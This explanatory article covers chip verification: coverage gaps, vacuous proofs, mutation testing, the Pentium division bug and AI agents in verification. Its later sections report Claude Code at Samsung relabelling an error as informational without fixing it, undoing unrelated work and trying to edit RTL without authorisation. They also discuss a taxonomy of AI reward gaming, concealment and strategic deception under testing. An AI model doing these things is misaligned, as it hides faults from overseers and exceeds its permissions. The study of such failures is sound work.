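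*Mutation Analysis with Coverage Discounting* (Lisherness, Lesperance and Cheng) examines a serial port, a circuit that sends and receives data one bit at a time. Its tests had covered 842 of 846 listed situations. The port had a loopback mode, which feeds the port's output back into its input. Three tests written for this mode switched it on, sent some data and read data back, but they didn't check that what came back matched what they had sent, so they would have passed even if the designers had never built the mode.

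They also tested a processor that had 16 test programs. The checker passed a program if a particular value appeared anywhere in its output. That was enough for most of the programs, which tested their own results before printing the value. One program instead printed a lot of data, presumably because its author expected the checker to compare all of it with the correct output.

Tests can also repeat the same operation without checking others. *VeriBugBench* (2026), a set of hardware debugging tasks, includes a memory whose original testbench wrote to address zero and read it back 100 times. It could have missed a fault at any other address. The researchers' replacement tests went through the other addresses, varied the data, and read and wrote at the same time.

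### Faults that a simulator cannot trigger

Simulation misses some faults because a simulator behaves differently from a real chip. For example, a simulator gives a signal the value X when it can't determine whether the signal is 0 or 1, such as when nothing has set a register since the power came on. In a real chip, that register would normally settle at 0 or 1.

Suppose the queue has a register that pauses it, and the designer forgot to set this register at start-up. The code ignores new items if the queue is paused and stores them otherwise. Verilog, a common language for RTL, treats an unknown condition as false, a behavior engineers call X-optimism. The simulated queue therefore always stores the items, but a real queue might start up paused and lose them.

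The opposite error causes false alarms. ANDing a signal with its own inverse always gives 0, but if the signal is X, the simulator gives X because it doesn't track that both unknowns come from the same signal. Engineers may then spend time on a fault that the real chip wouldn't have.

Parts of a chip often run on separate clocks, so a signal from one part may change at almost the same moment as a register in another part reads it. The register can then hover between 0 and 1 before settling unpredictably on one of them. Ordinary RTL simulation does not model this and gives the register a clean value every time.

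Suppose the queue's writer and reader use different clocks, and the writer's side sends the reader the number of stored items in binary. When the number goes from 7 to 8, its last four bits change from 0111 to 1000. In a real chip, some bits may arrive before the reader's clock ticks and others after, so the reader could receive any number from 0 to 15. The simulator normally changes all the bits at the same instant, so the reader receives 7 or 8 no matter how often the engineers repeat the test. Designers can avoid the problem with a Gray code, which counts by changing only one bit at each step. They also use separate tools that search the RTL for unsafe crossings between clocks.

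Coverage would show neither fault, because the relevant lines run and the listed situations occur. Start-up faults are especially easy to miss because engineers also often test resets poorly. Almost none of the testbenches Brownell describes originally reset the chip more than once during a test.

### Empty proofs

Formal verification doesn't require engineers to choose inputs. They write a property that the design must have, and a tool tries to prove mathematically that the property is true in every state the design can reach. For the queue, one property might be that if a write and a read arrive while it is full, it still contains 16 items afterwards. The tool would find the bug in the first line of the RTL without anyone having to think of the test.

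Most properties have the form "if A happens, then B must follow." Such a property is true if A never happens, whatever B is. Engineers also give the tool assumptions about the rest of the chip. If one of these wrongly rules out writes to a full queue, the tool will prove a property about such writes even if the design has a bug in handling them. Engineers call such a proof vacuous, or empty. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of a property about what happens when a counter is above 1, in a design where the counter may never get past 1.

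Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of properties passed in this way during the first formal runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, an empty proof always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions. A later paper, *Vacuity in practice* by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites reports that engineers did not consider every empty proof they found to be a problem. For example, a property about an optional feature will be empty in a version of the chip without that feature.

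Language models that write properties produce empty proofs at similar rates. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) tested two such systems on two designs, and between 22% and 33% of the properties passed vacuously. Many referred to signals that did not exist in the RTL. Formal coverage was still between 70% and 86%, which Mali and Karfa attribute mainly to the empty proofs. An engineer can guard against this by asking the tool for an example in which the property's triggering condition occurs. If the tool proves that no such example exists, the property has tested nothing.

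That safeguard doesn't help if the property itself is wrong. Mali and Karfa had a model write properties from the RTL of a faulty adder. The adder lost a carry whenever exactly one of the two bits was 1 and a carry came in from the previous position. Only 5 of the 14 properties held for a correct adder. As with the agents' tests in the second section, a check that takes its expected results from the code can repeat the code's mistakes.

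### Grading a testbench with planted faults

Engineers can test the testbench itself by planting a fault in the design and running the tests again. The fault might turn a plus into a minus or hold a signal at 0. If a test that used to pass now fails, the testbench has caught the fault. Otherwise, the result shows which step is missing:

| Result | Missing step | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No test runs the changed code | Trigger | Add a test |
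| The changed code runs, but the outputs stay the same | Carry | Add tests, or check values inside the design |
| The outputs change, but every test passes | Compare | Add or repair a checker |

In one part of a processor at Analog Devices, the testbench caught 5,258 planted faults. Another 411 were in code that ran, but they didn't affect the outputs, and 16 changed the outputs without failing a test. In the company's worst testbenches, up to 30% of the planted faults never reached a checker, although ordinary coverage would typically have counted the code containing them as covered.

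The method also works for formal proofs. In *An Efficient Methodology for Mutation-Coverage-Collection of Formal-Property-Checking*, Busch describes how the chipmaker Infineon plants a fault and tries to prove each property again. If the proof still succeeds, that property can't detect the fault. This is another way to find empty proofs, because they usually succeed whatever fault is planted.

The main drawback of grading a testbench with planted faults is the time it takes. Brownell gives an example with 10,000 faults and 200 tests that each take 30 seconds, running on ten machines. Running all the tests once takes 10 minutes. Grading the testbench would take 500 minutes if the first test caught every fault, and almost 70 days if no test caught any. An engineer then needs between an hour and a day to investigate each fault the tests missed. Brownell's teams usually allow two weeks for this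 work. They require the tests to run all the changed code and detect every changed output, apart from exceptions they have reviewed. They also aim for fewer than 10% of faults to leave the outputs unchanged, but often waive this target when time is short.

A testbench can't reach a perfect score if some planted faults don't change the design's behaviour, and engineers may have to study the code to identify these faults. The score can also be too high. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip-design benchmarks, found that its own software had counted 96 of 1,245 planted faults as caught because the changed code failed to compile. Of the remaining 1,149, simulation caught 1,105, or 96.2%. Removing the invalid faults made little difference to the overall score, but a task where most of the planted faults failed to compile could have passed the audit without any evidence that its tests worked.

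Lisherness and colleagues used planted faults to correct the coverage figure. If a fault prevented a listed situation from occurring and no test failed, they stopped counting that situation as covered. For the processor with the 16 test programs, this reduced the number of covered situations from 2,091 to 1,439. When they changed the checker to compare the whole output, the number rose to 1,566. The share of planted faults that the tests caught rose only from 34% to 35%, so it would barely have shown how weak the original checker was.

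### Does higher coverage mean finding more bugs?

Software researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts the number of faults a set of tests will catch. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known sceptical study. Larger sets of tests tend to cover more code and catch more faults, so the two could rise together even if coverage mattered little. According to the conclusions quoted by It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), a site about software research, the correlation was moderate to high when the researchers ignored the number of tests, but typically low to moderate when they controlled for it.

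Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that the number of tests does not confound the relationship between coverage and fault detection. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing only sets of equal size may remove much of the benefit of aiming for coverage. In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) found that across a large set of open-source projects, the share of statements the tests ran was the best predictor of how many planted faults they caught, ahead of more elaborate measures such as the share of paths through the code.

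Studies like these use planted faults, which are useful only if tests that catch them also catch real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, using 357 real faults from five programs. Tests that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones, independently of code coverage, so a planted-fault score adds information to the coverage figure.

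The evidence from chips is less favourable to coverage, at least as a guide for choosing tests. In *Encarsia*, Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) studied 177 real bugs in open-source processors and found that they could imitate them by connecting the wrong signal or altering a condition. They planted bugs of both kinds in three processors and proved that each had an effect a program could detect. They then ran three fuzzers, tools that test a processor with large numbers of randomly generated programs. Two of the fuzzers favour programs that increase coverage.

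The fuzzers found 40% to 42% of the planted bugs. According to the *Encarsia* web page, the two that used coverage found the same bugs when the researchers switched the coverage feedback off. The researchers suggest that almost any program increases coverage on a modern processor, so the feedback gives little guidance. Their result concerns the coverage measures in these fuzzers, and they don't conclude that coverage can never help.

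Fuzzers may find more bugs if they also use what is known about past bugs. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer in which a language model first writes programs to reach uncovered code, then targets the kinds of code that contained bugs before. Its condition coverage was 5.8 percentage points higher than that of the best existing fuzzer, and its share of bugs found was 21.1 points higher. Since the system changed several things at once, the higher coverage may account for only a small part of the increase in bugs found.

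Low coverage is a good reason to keep testing, because tests can't trigger a fault in logic they never exercise. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a design is right, particularly when an AI agent has written the checks to raise the score. Pothireddypalli and colleagues had agents add properties until coverage reached a target. With GPT-5, the properties for a memory scheduler increased from 22 to 103, and formal coverage from 46% to 68%. The researchers judged the results by coverage and the share of properties the verification tool could prove. Planting faults in the scheduler would show whether the 81 extra properties catch any bugs the original 22 miss.

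## How do bugs get past a chip test suite that passes?

An escape is a bug that passes every check at one stage of a project and reaches the next, where it usually costs more to fix. The cost rises most sharply once the chip is manufactured. Factories print chips using a set of masks, and correcting the logic usually means buying new ones. A full set for a 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. If the chips are already on sale, the manufacturer may have to replace them too.

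### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers faster than its predecessor because it looked up each digit of the answer in a table built into the chip. At each step, the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder selected a cell that held the next digit: −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The table had 2,048 cells, and 1,066 of them should have held a digit. Five of those should have held 2 but held 0.

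To see why this matters, let d be the divisor, r the current remainder and q the digit from the table. Each step calculates a new remainder,

r′ = 4r − q × d,

and the method works as long as the remainder stays between −⅔d and ⅔d. Suppose 4r is 2.6d. A digit of 2 leaves a remainder of 0.6d, which is within the limits, but a digit of 0 leaves 2.6d. Later digits can't make up the difference. Each is worth a quarter of the one before, so even if all of them were 2, together they would add only two-thirds of a unit in the place where the chip needed about 2.6.

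The errors usually appeared in the ninth or tenth significant digit, but some were larger. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, and a flawed Pentium gave 1.33374.

Random tests were unlikely to find this. Only about 5 in 1,024 divisors could lead to a missing cell, and the remainder also had to land on that cell. An Intel engineering manager, quoted in Abort Retry Fail's *Intel*, put the rate at one error in 9 to 10 billion pairs of numbers. By the rule of three from the second section, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. A 66 MHz Pentium took about 40 clock cycles per division, so it could run them all in four and a half hours. On a simulator that managed 1,000 cycles a second, they would take 34 years.

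Even that might not have been enough. Intel said the five values were lost when software converted the table into the pattern for manufacture. If so, the designers may have simulated a version of the chip that had the correct table, and no number of simulated divisions would have revealed the fault in the version Intel sold.

Mathematicians worked out the five missing entries in 1995 from the pattern of wrong answers. That method can't reveal a missing entry that never causes a wrong answer. The hardware historian Ken Shirriff later examined the chip's circuits under a microscope and found 16 faulty entries, according to Grimm's *30 year old pentium fdiv bug tracked down in the silicon*. Intel's account of five missing entries may be incomplete.

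### Discovery and recall

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the bug while studying twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. He was adding up their reciprocals, which required a very large number of precise divisions. In June 1994, shortly after he added a Pentium to his group of computers, he noticed that some results disagreed. He spent four months ruling out other causes, such as errors in his program or a faulty motherboard, before reporting the problem to Intel in October. Intel had found the bug by June and started on a fix, but had told nobody outside the company.

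*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Shirriff's study of the Pentium, recounts that Intel considered the chip's division bug "an extremely minor technical problem" and estimated that a user would see an error once every 27,000 years. According to Shirriff, IBM, which also made a rival processor, estimated once every 24 days and stopped selling computers with Pentium chips.

Much of the gap comes from assumptions about how people use their computers. At one error in 9 billion divisions, Intel's figure corresponds to about 900 divisions a day. IBM's would require either 375 million a day at the same error rate or numbers that reach the missing cells more often than random ones do. Nicely could not have used either figure to predict how often his own work would go wrong, because he was doing far more divisions than most people and wasn't choosing the numbers at random.

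In December 1994, after weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request. It recorded a charge of $475 million (about $915 million in 2025 dollars) for replacing chips and writing off stock. To correct the design, Intel filled all the unused cells of the table with 2s instead of just restoring the missing entries, which also let the table take up a third less space.

### Proving the arithmetic

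The bug encouraged chipmakers to prove their arithmetic correct instead of only testing it. A proof of the Pentium's division method can go cell by cell, showing that each cell's digit keeps the next remainder within the limits for every divisor and remainder that select that cell. If this is true of every cell that a division can reach, and the first remainder is within the limits, then all later ones are too. Checking about a thousand cells therefore covers every possible division. The double-precision numbers that most scientific programs use have about 2 × 10³¹ combinations of digits to divide, far too many to test one at a time.

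In 1996 researchers published an automated proof technique that could handle this kind of division. Intel then used formal proofs in developing the Pentium 4 and found several bugs that could have led to another recall. Its 2008 Nehalem design was the first to be checked mainly by formal verification. A proof applies only to the version of a design that engineers give the tool. If the Pentium's table did lose values on the way to the factory, engineers would also have had to check the converted table.

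### How often does the first version of a chip work?

Siemens, which sells chip verification software, has surveyed the industry with Wilson Research Group since 2007. In their survey *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said the first manufactured version was ready for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most said it took several attempts.

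Results are no better for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers can change after manufacture. In the 2026 survey, 98% of the engineers working on FPGA designs said at least one significant bug had escaped into production, according to Verification Academy, Siemens' training site. The figure for 2024 was 87%.

The 5% is a share of respondents, not of all chips, and two respondents could have worked on the same chip. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 320 respondents on custom chip projects, so the 5% is about 16 people. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But projects to build processors and AI accelerators were especially well represented, and those chips are hard to get right.

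The long-term trend is also less certain than it looks. For about two decades, around 30% of projects succeeded with the first version, then the share fell to 24% in 2022. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the surveys up to 2022 recruited people from industry lists, while those from 2024 onwards used a company that supplies survey participants. Siemens therefore advises against directly comparing results from before and after that change. It regards the 2024 and 2026 results as comparable, but Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample also came from industry lists. If so, the fall from 14.4% to 5% may also partly reflect a change in who answered.

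Companies make new versions of a chip, called respins, for many reasons. Logic and functional errors ranked first in the 2022 survey, accounting for about half of the failures, according to SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry. Problems with analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield followed. In the 2026 survey, logic errors remained a major cause, and respondents also named firmware, safety, security and timing. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to an executive at Synopsys, another maker of chip design software, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The 5% figure therefore doesn't mean that tests missed a logic bug in the other 95% of projects.

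Some of the logic errors begin in the specification. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) lists design errors as their leading root cause, but respondents to the 2022 survey also often blamed specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. The tests can't catch such an error if the reference model contains it too.

Siemens attributes the recent decline mainly to a change in the kind of complexity engineers face, because chips now depend more on software and on interactions between their parts, but it acknowledges that the study doesn't establish a cause. Siemens also has a commercial interest in persuading chipmakers that they need better verification tools.

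### Bugs that the scoreboard never compared

In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, to see how many a particular set of passing tests would miss. They used OpenTitan's own testbenches unchanged, so the gaps they found were already there. In this experiment, the regression for the four blocks (the set of tests that engineers rerun after each change) had 26 tests.

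GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, wrote 564 bugs, each a change to one line of the design. Of these, 241 passed every test. The researchers removed 173 of these. Some were duplicates, some didn't change what the block did, and some were real bugs whose effects never reached the block's outputs during the tests. They also dropped cases that their proof tool couldn't decide or that didn't fit the experiment for technical reasons.

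This left 68 bugs. In each case, the tests exercised the bug and at least one of the block's outputs differed from the original design's, but every test passed. The scoreboard therefore either didn't compare the affected behaviour or compared it wrongly.

| Block | What its scoreboard compared | What it didn't compare | Bugs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse generator | Pulses with the expected period | Pulses with any other period, outputs that stayed fully on or off, and the delay before a pulse | 15 of 24 |
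| Pattern generator | The data bits sent | The clock's timing and the output levels when idle | 8 of 16 |
| SPI host, which exchanges data with other chips | The bytes sent and received | The timing of the signal that selects the other chip | 14 of 16 |
| Random number generator | The numbers and the status of each command | The alert signals | 4 of 12 |

The pulse generator's scoreboard had an especially bad gap. It discarded any pulse that had the wrong period and reported no error, so a bug that changed the period would also stop the scoreboard from checking the pulse.

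The random number generator had tests for some errors, but its main error test switched off the check for the most serious alert. The tests checked that a less serious alert came on for badly encoded settings, but didn't check this for other kinds of error.

### Searching the recordings of passing tests

The scoreboards didn't check these signals, but a simulator can record them. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues built a system that reruns selected tests, records the signals and looks for behaviour that contradicts the specification. It uses Claude Opus 5.5 in three separate roles.

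In the first role, the model receives the specification and the recorded signals, including those inside the block, but never the design code. One short test of the pulse generator recorded 389 signals over 51,000 clock cycles, which is almost 20 million values. The system compresses these losslessly by describing stretches in which a signal stays constant, counts or repeats a pattern. The researchers ask the model which behaviour doesn't match the specification, rather than whether the behaviour is allowed, because the second question could encourage the model to look for a reading of the specification that excuses it.

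In the second role, the model turns each suspicion into assertions, or formal properties, such as "when the user disables a channel, its outputs return to their inactive levels." The model gets an excerpt of the code so that it can use the right signal names and conditions, but it must take the required behaviour from the specification to avoid copying the bug.

A formal verification tool then tries to prove each assertion. If one is false, the tool produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to a violation. In its third role, the model converts that sequence into a test that engineers can run in the original testbench.

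An assertion can fail because the model wrote the wrong rule, so the researchers counted a bug as confirmed only if an assertion failed on the faulty design and the tool could prove the same assertion on the original. They also required that the assertion's triggering condition could occur in the original, which ruled out the empty proofs described in the previous section.

In the first role, the model correctly described the planted bug's effect in 55 of the 68 cases. The full system confirmed 41 of them. In the other 14, the model didn't write an assertion that met the standard. For 36 of the 41 confirmed bugs, the system also produced a working test in which the assertion failed and OpenTitan's scoreboard still reported a pass. A typical run took about ten minutes, most of it spent on simulation.

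The researchers also had the model write assertions from the specification and a list of signal names, without any recordings. This version found 11 of the 68 bugs. The recordings probably explain much of the difference, because they let the model write rules about behaviour that had gone wrong. But the simpler version also received no code excerpts, and it ran only once for each of the four blocks, while the full system ran separately for every bug.

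In the 13 cases where the model missed the bug, it focused on another contradiction that was also in the original design. Several of these bugs removed a behaviour instead of changing it, and a missing event is harder to spot in a recording than a wrong value. One stopped the random number generator from ever raising its most serious alert.

### What would change in a real project

The experiment had a clean copy of each design, which a real project lacks. Of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool, 86 were wrong by the researchers' standard and only 71 identified a planted bug. The tool rejected the 86 automatically by showing that they also failed on the clean copy. Simulating the clean copy would not have been enough, since several of the wrong assertions failed on the faulty design but not on the clean copy under the same test. In a real project, an engineer would have to examine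 each failed assertion and decide whether the design or the assertion was at fault.

Most of the wrong assertions were still reasonable readings of the documentation. All 31 in the pattern generator came from one documented rule that the original design doesn't follow. An engineer might well want to know about that mismatch, but would find 31 reports of it frustrating. In the SPI host, most of the wrong assertions set tighter limits on a delay than the design did.

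The system confirmed 41 of the 68 changes as bugs, or 60%. Its success rate on real violations could be higher, because some of the other 27 changes may not violate the specification.

OpenTitan's usual testing might also have caught some of the 68. Its tests make random choices determined by a number called a seed. The researchers ran each test with one seed, but OpenTitan normally uses more. The results are therefore better evidence of gaps in the scoreboards than of how many bugs would escape OpenTitan's usual testing. Real bugs may also be harder to find than one-line changes written by a small model.

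Claude may also have known the design already, because OpenTitan is public and its code may have been in the training data. The researchers argue that this can't explain the results because they planted the bugs themselves. Claude can't have seen those bugs in training, but it could still have remembered how the original design behaves and noticed the difference. A company's private design would be a better test.

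The method also depends on what the existing tests exercise. The researchers removed bugs that never affected an output during the tests, because a recording of those tests would show nothing wrong at the outputs. A bug like the Pentium's would have been removed too, unless a test happened to reach a missing cell.

### Contradictions in the original designs

The researchers also ran the first step on the four original designs, which had no planted bugs. The model made nine reports, and the researchers confirmed that each described a real contradiction between OpenTitan's documentation and its design. Six concerned the same rule in the pattern generator, so there were four different contradictions. This suggests that the model doesn't often invent faults, though four designs are a small sample.

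According to the documentation, disabling a channel of the pattern generator resets the channel and returns its outputs to their inactive levels, but in the design, the channel stays active if the user disables it partway through a pattern. The random number generator is documented as acknowledging a request only after the requester has consumed all the random data, but in the design it does so as soon as the data is ready. The other two contradictions concerned a one-cycle delay on the pulse generator's output and the value of a counter while the SPI host is idle.

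The comparison doesn't show whether the documentation or the design is wrong. Either way, a programmer who relied on the documentation could write software that stops a pattern too late or treats a request as finished too early. OpenTitan's regression tests had passed with all four contradictions present.

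## How far does the chip experience carry over to AI agents?

Chip companies have begun to give verification work to AI agents. This work should suit agents better than most jobs because they usually have a long specification, a simulator that will run any test they write, and a coverage report that lists what the tests have missed. An agent that builds a web page may have only a short request to work from.

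### Agents that raise coverage

*Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (Patel, Chhabria and Arora, 2026) tested two agents, both using GPT-5.2, on 19 hardware designs of 101 to 8,580 lines. One was Codex, with free use of a command line. The other had seven tools made for the task, including one that compiled a test, simulated it and returned the coverage. Both agents had to work through the design's external inputs and couldn't force internal signals to a value. Each stopped when it reached 100% coverage, made no progress for five rounds or filled its context window.

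Both agents reached 100% on 12 of the 13 designs that the researchers classed as easy. On the six hard ones, the specialised agent levelled off at about 96% to 99%. The researchers then classified the remaining gaps in six designs, and a verification expert checked the reason for each.

About 7% of the gaps came from the method and about 92% from the agent's reasoning. Some of the method gaps were in circuits that the designers had wired to a constant value, or in code that no input can reach, so no test of this kind could have closed them. Half of all the gaps could be closed only by activating several parts of the design in a coordinated way, and another 40% only by a correct exchange of signals over many steps. The paper also reports 38 gaps due to the method and 35 due to reasoning, but these figures apparently count groups of related gaps instead of single coverage points.

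The agent often explained correctly which test was missing but couldn't write it. One design was a controller for CAN, which carries messages between a car's components. Closing the controller's remaining coverage gaps required messages that were correct to the last bit and arrived at exactly the right time. In *FeatureArc*, by contrast, agents rarely noticed their earlier errors but repaired most of those they did notice. The coverage report probably explains much of the difference, because it shows the agent where to look.

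Better models will probably close more of these gaps. With the same tools, the smaller GPT-5-mini fell about 30 percentage points short of GPT-5.2 on the CAN controller, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

But the experiment measured only coverage. The agents wrote inputs for the designs, but not the comparisons that would detect a wrong output. They also proposed gaps to exclude from the count, for engineers to review. That review matters because excluding a gap raises the coverage score just as testing it would.

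In *Agentic AI for Chip Design Verification*, Marosok, Halm and colleagues classify the ways such agents fail. They argue that language models can't finish the last stretch of coverage on their own because they reason poorly about time, lose track of the many states a design can be in, and make things up when no tool corrects them. Agents can run tools, which helps keep them from making things up, but they also misuse those tools and overlook information in the middle of long inputs. The difficulty with time is consistent with the gaps Patel and colleagues found, most of which depended on the order of events.

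### The relabelled error at Samsung

Samsung's chip design division, System LSI, gave its software developers access to Claude Code in May 2026 and later extended access to chip design and verification. *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap* (Jeong, 2026) reports that one verification task, checking the data connections inside a custom chip that combined many functions, took two days, although engineers had expected it to take more than a month. Samsung counted this as a 15-fold gain, according to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*.

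The design of the chip's memory controller had not arrived when work began, so Claude Code built a test environment with placeholder blocks. This let engineers start looking for errors early. But a pass in that environment is only reliable if the placeholders behave like the real controller, so some checking would still have to be done later. The 15-fold figure also compares the two days with an estimate, because nobody did the same job without the agent.

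Claude Code made several mistakes in the division's work. In one case, TechSpot reports, it reclassified an error as an informational message without fixing the cause, so a search of the log for errors would have missed it. When an engineer asked it to reverse a feature, it also undid unrelated finished work. And it tried to change RTL code without authorisation.

SamMobile (2026) attributes these mistakes to the agent's lack of context about how parts of the hardware depend on each other. That is a plausible explanation for undoing the wrong work, but it explains the relabelled error less well, unless the agent had reason to think the message was harmless. Engineers sometimes lower the severity of a message for good reasons, and the agent's log would be the best evidence of whether it had one. Samsung treats the tool as an assistant, and its engineers review the output before it can affect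 a chip.

### What Siemens' tools check

In July 2026 Siemens announced AI agents, which it calls self-verifying, for designing chips and circuit boards. Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* explains that separate programs, rather than the agents themselves, check each decision before the agent takes the next step. (EDA stands for electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips.) Siemens calls these programs physics-based engines. They are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result.

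The main example is library characterisation. Chip designers build much of a chip from small ready-made circuits called cells, and they need tables of each cell's speed and power use at different voltages and temperatures. In the example, an engineer tells the agent to produce and verify these tables, says nobody will be available to answer questions, and goes to bed. Siemens says the job takes days instead of weeks.

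A circuit simulator can calculate a cell's speed far more reliably than a language model can judge it, so an agent that uses one has a real advantage over an agent that only rereads its own work. But the simulator calculates only what the agent sets up, so every number in the tables can be correct even if the agent left out a temperature that the chip will face. An agent told to resolve all problems overnight could also resolve one the way Claude Code did at Samsung. Unlike Zou and colleagues' study of their circuit-board checker, Siemens' announcement gives no error rate, so "self-verifying" is only a vendor's claim for now.

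### Coverage for behaviour

Yoav Hollander helped create coverage-driven verification, in which engineers generate random tests and use coverage to decide where to test next. He later worked at Foretellix, which sells tools for testing self-driving cars. Between June and August 2026 he proposed using the same method to train and test the behaviour of AI models. He argues by analogy and has no experiments with the method on AI models yet.

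Hollander (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, starts from a list of dimensions along which situations differ, such as the agent's role, the severity of the case and the kind of temptation the agent faces. Each dimension has several values; temptation, for example, might be profit, reputation or self-preservation. Six dimensions of three values each give 3⁶ = 729 complete combinations, and every further dimension of that size triples the number. Hollander would therefore begin by crossing two dimensions at a time and choosing values for the other dimensions at random. The six dimensions form 15 pairs with nine combinations each, or 135 in all, and every test covers 15 of these, one from each pair.

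The resulting table shows how often the tests have reached each combination and how often the model failed there. In Hollander's invented example, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails 0.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for an AI researcher tempted by reputation. But the tests of the chief executive have reached only 23% of their target, so the lower failure rate is based on less evidence than planned.

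A medical example in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* shows why crossing matters. An AI system learns to treat patients from cases in which a doctor was present mainly when the patient was seriously ill. In the simplest version, its training looks like this:

| | Doctor present | No doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Severe case | In training | Missing |
| Mild case | Missing | In training |

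The developers want the system to be careful whenever a case is severe, but in training a doctor is present for every severe case and absent for every mild one. A system that is careful whenever a doctor is present behaves the same way in these cases and earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor either rule. Measuring coverage of severity and supervision separately won't expose the problem, because the cases include both severities and both kinds of supervision and so score 100% on each. Measuring coverage of their combinations shows that severe cases without a doctor and mild cases with one are missing. Testing the system on a severe case without a doctor shows which rule it has learned, and adding such cases to the training can correct it if it has learned the wrong one.

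Hollander would use the table for training as well as testing. He builds on a finding by Anthropic that examples of good behaviour barely improved Claude's conduct, while fictional stories and documents about its principles cut misbehaviour to less than a third. He suggests writing a few such stories for each combination, testing the model on all of them, and testing again after reinforcement learning, which might undo some of the improvement.

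In the comments on *Coverage-Driven Alignment*, a reader called David objected that most of it is superfluous if developers rely on giving a model good character. He said that chief executives don't become more ethical with experience, but agreed that coverage could help guard against decline during reinforcement learning. Hollander replied that developers still have to find out where the character training worked, and that an instruction to have good character doesn't explicitly cover fixing prices with a competitor.

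David's objection to using the table is somewhat persuasive for training, since Anthropic's result suggests that understanding the reasons matters more than seeing many cases. The objection is much weaker for testing, because a developer can't assume that a model with good character in ordinary conversations will keep it when nobody is supervising and its instructions conflict.

### Six kinds of failure

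Hollander distinguishes six ways the medical system could fail to do what its developers intend. He thinks only the first five overlap with ordinary bugs.

| Kind of failure | What the medical system does | What testing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | Marks borderline symptoms as resolved because this raises its reward and no rule forbids it | Find the missing rule so that developers can add it |
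| Goal misgeneralisation | Takes care when a doctor is present instead of when the case is severe | Cross the two dimensions |
| Motivated reasoning | Prescribes an overpriced treatment that its reward favours, and sincerely gives a medical reason | Find the pattern, though it may be unclear what the system "knew" |
| Knowing reward-satisfaction | Cuts corners openly, against rules that it normally follows | Measure it directly, since the system hides nothing |
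| Partial hiding | Cuts corners and conceals this where it expects a check | Probe unusual situations where it has not prepared to hide |
| Strategic deception | Pursues a hidden aim over many tasks and adapts to the tests themselves | Provide clues at most, so developers also need monitoring and containment |

Accidental and deliberate hiding are hard to tell apart. A system that behaves well whenever it detects a test may have picked this up by accident, or may be doing it to protect some other aim. Testing can also make bugs seem deliberately hidden, because once engineers have fixed the common ones, those that remain are in obscure places, whether or not anything put them there.

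Hollander is fairly confident about the overlap with bugs but much less so about strategic deception. Hollander (2025) had already named deception as a hard gap that an earlier version of his method would leave open. If tests of a car stop finding new failures, the remaining risk may be acceptable or the tests may be stuck. A capable AI model may also have adapted to the tests. Fixing the first five kinds of failure makes this last possibility easier to examine, because fewer innocent explanations are left.

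He also suggests testing versions of the model saved earlier in training. If deception develops gradually, an early version may deceive clumsily and be easier to catch. The method would fail if a model could work out the whole strategy while reasoning about a single task, because no earlier version would have a partly developed strategy to detect.

### Specifications and reference models

How much of the chip method carries over depends on what an agent's work has in common with a chip. The answer can be different for the code an agent delivers and for how the agent behaves.

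Chip engineers usually have a written specification. It may be wrong in places, but they can derive hundreds of checks from it. A coding agent may get only a few sentences of instructions, with other requirements implied by the existing code or known only to the user. Agents that implement a published file format or network protocol are closer to the chip engineers' position.

For an agent's conduct, the specification consists of general rules from the model's developer and instructions from the businesses and people using it. Such rules leave out many situations. Hollander describes a delivery robot that stopped and blocked a wheelchair user from leaving a street crossing. Its designers had not considered that a robot standing still could be dangerous. He says such gaps in specifications do more damage in his field than ordinary programming errors. A coverage table has the same weakness,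 because people can cross only the dimensions they have thought of. The problem grows for an agent that runs a company, since every new line of business adds dimensions. Hollander considers this perhaps the hardest part of his proposal.

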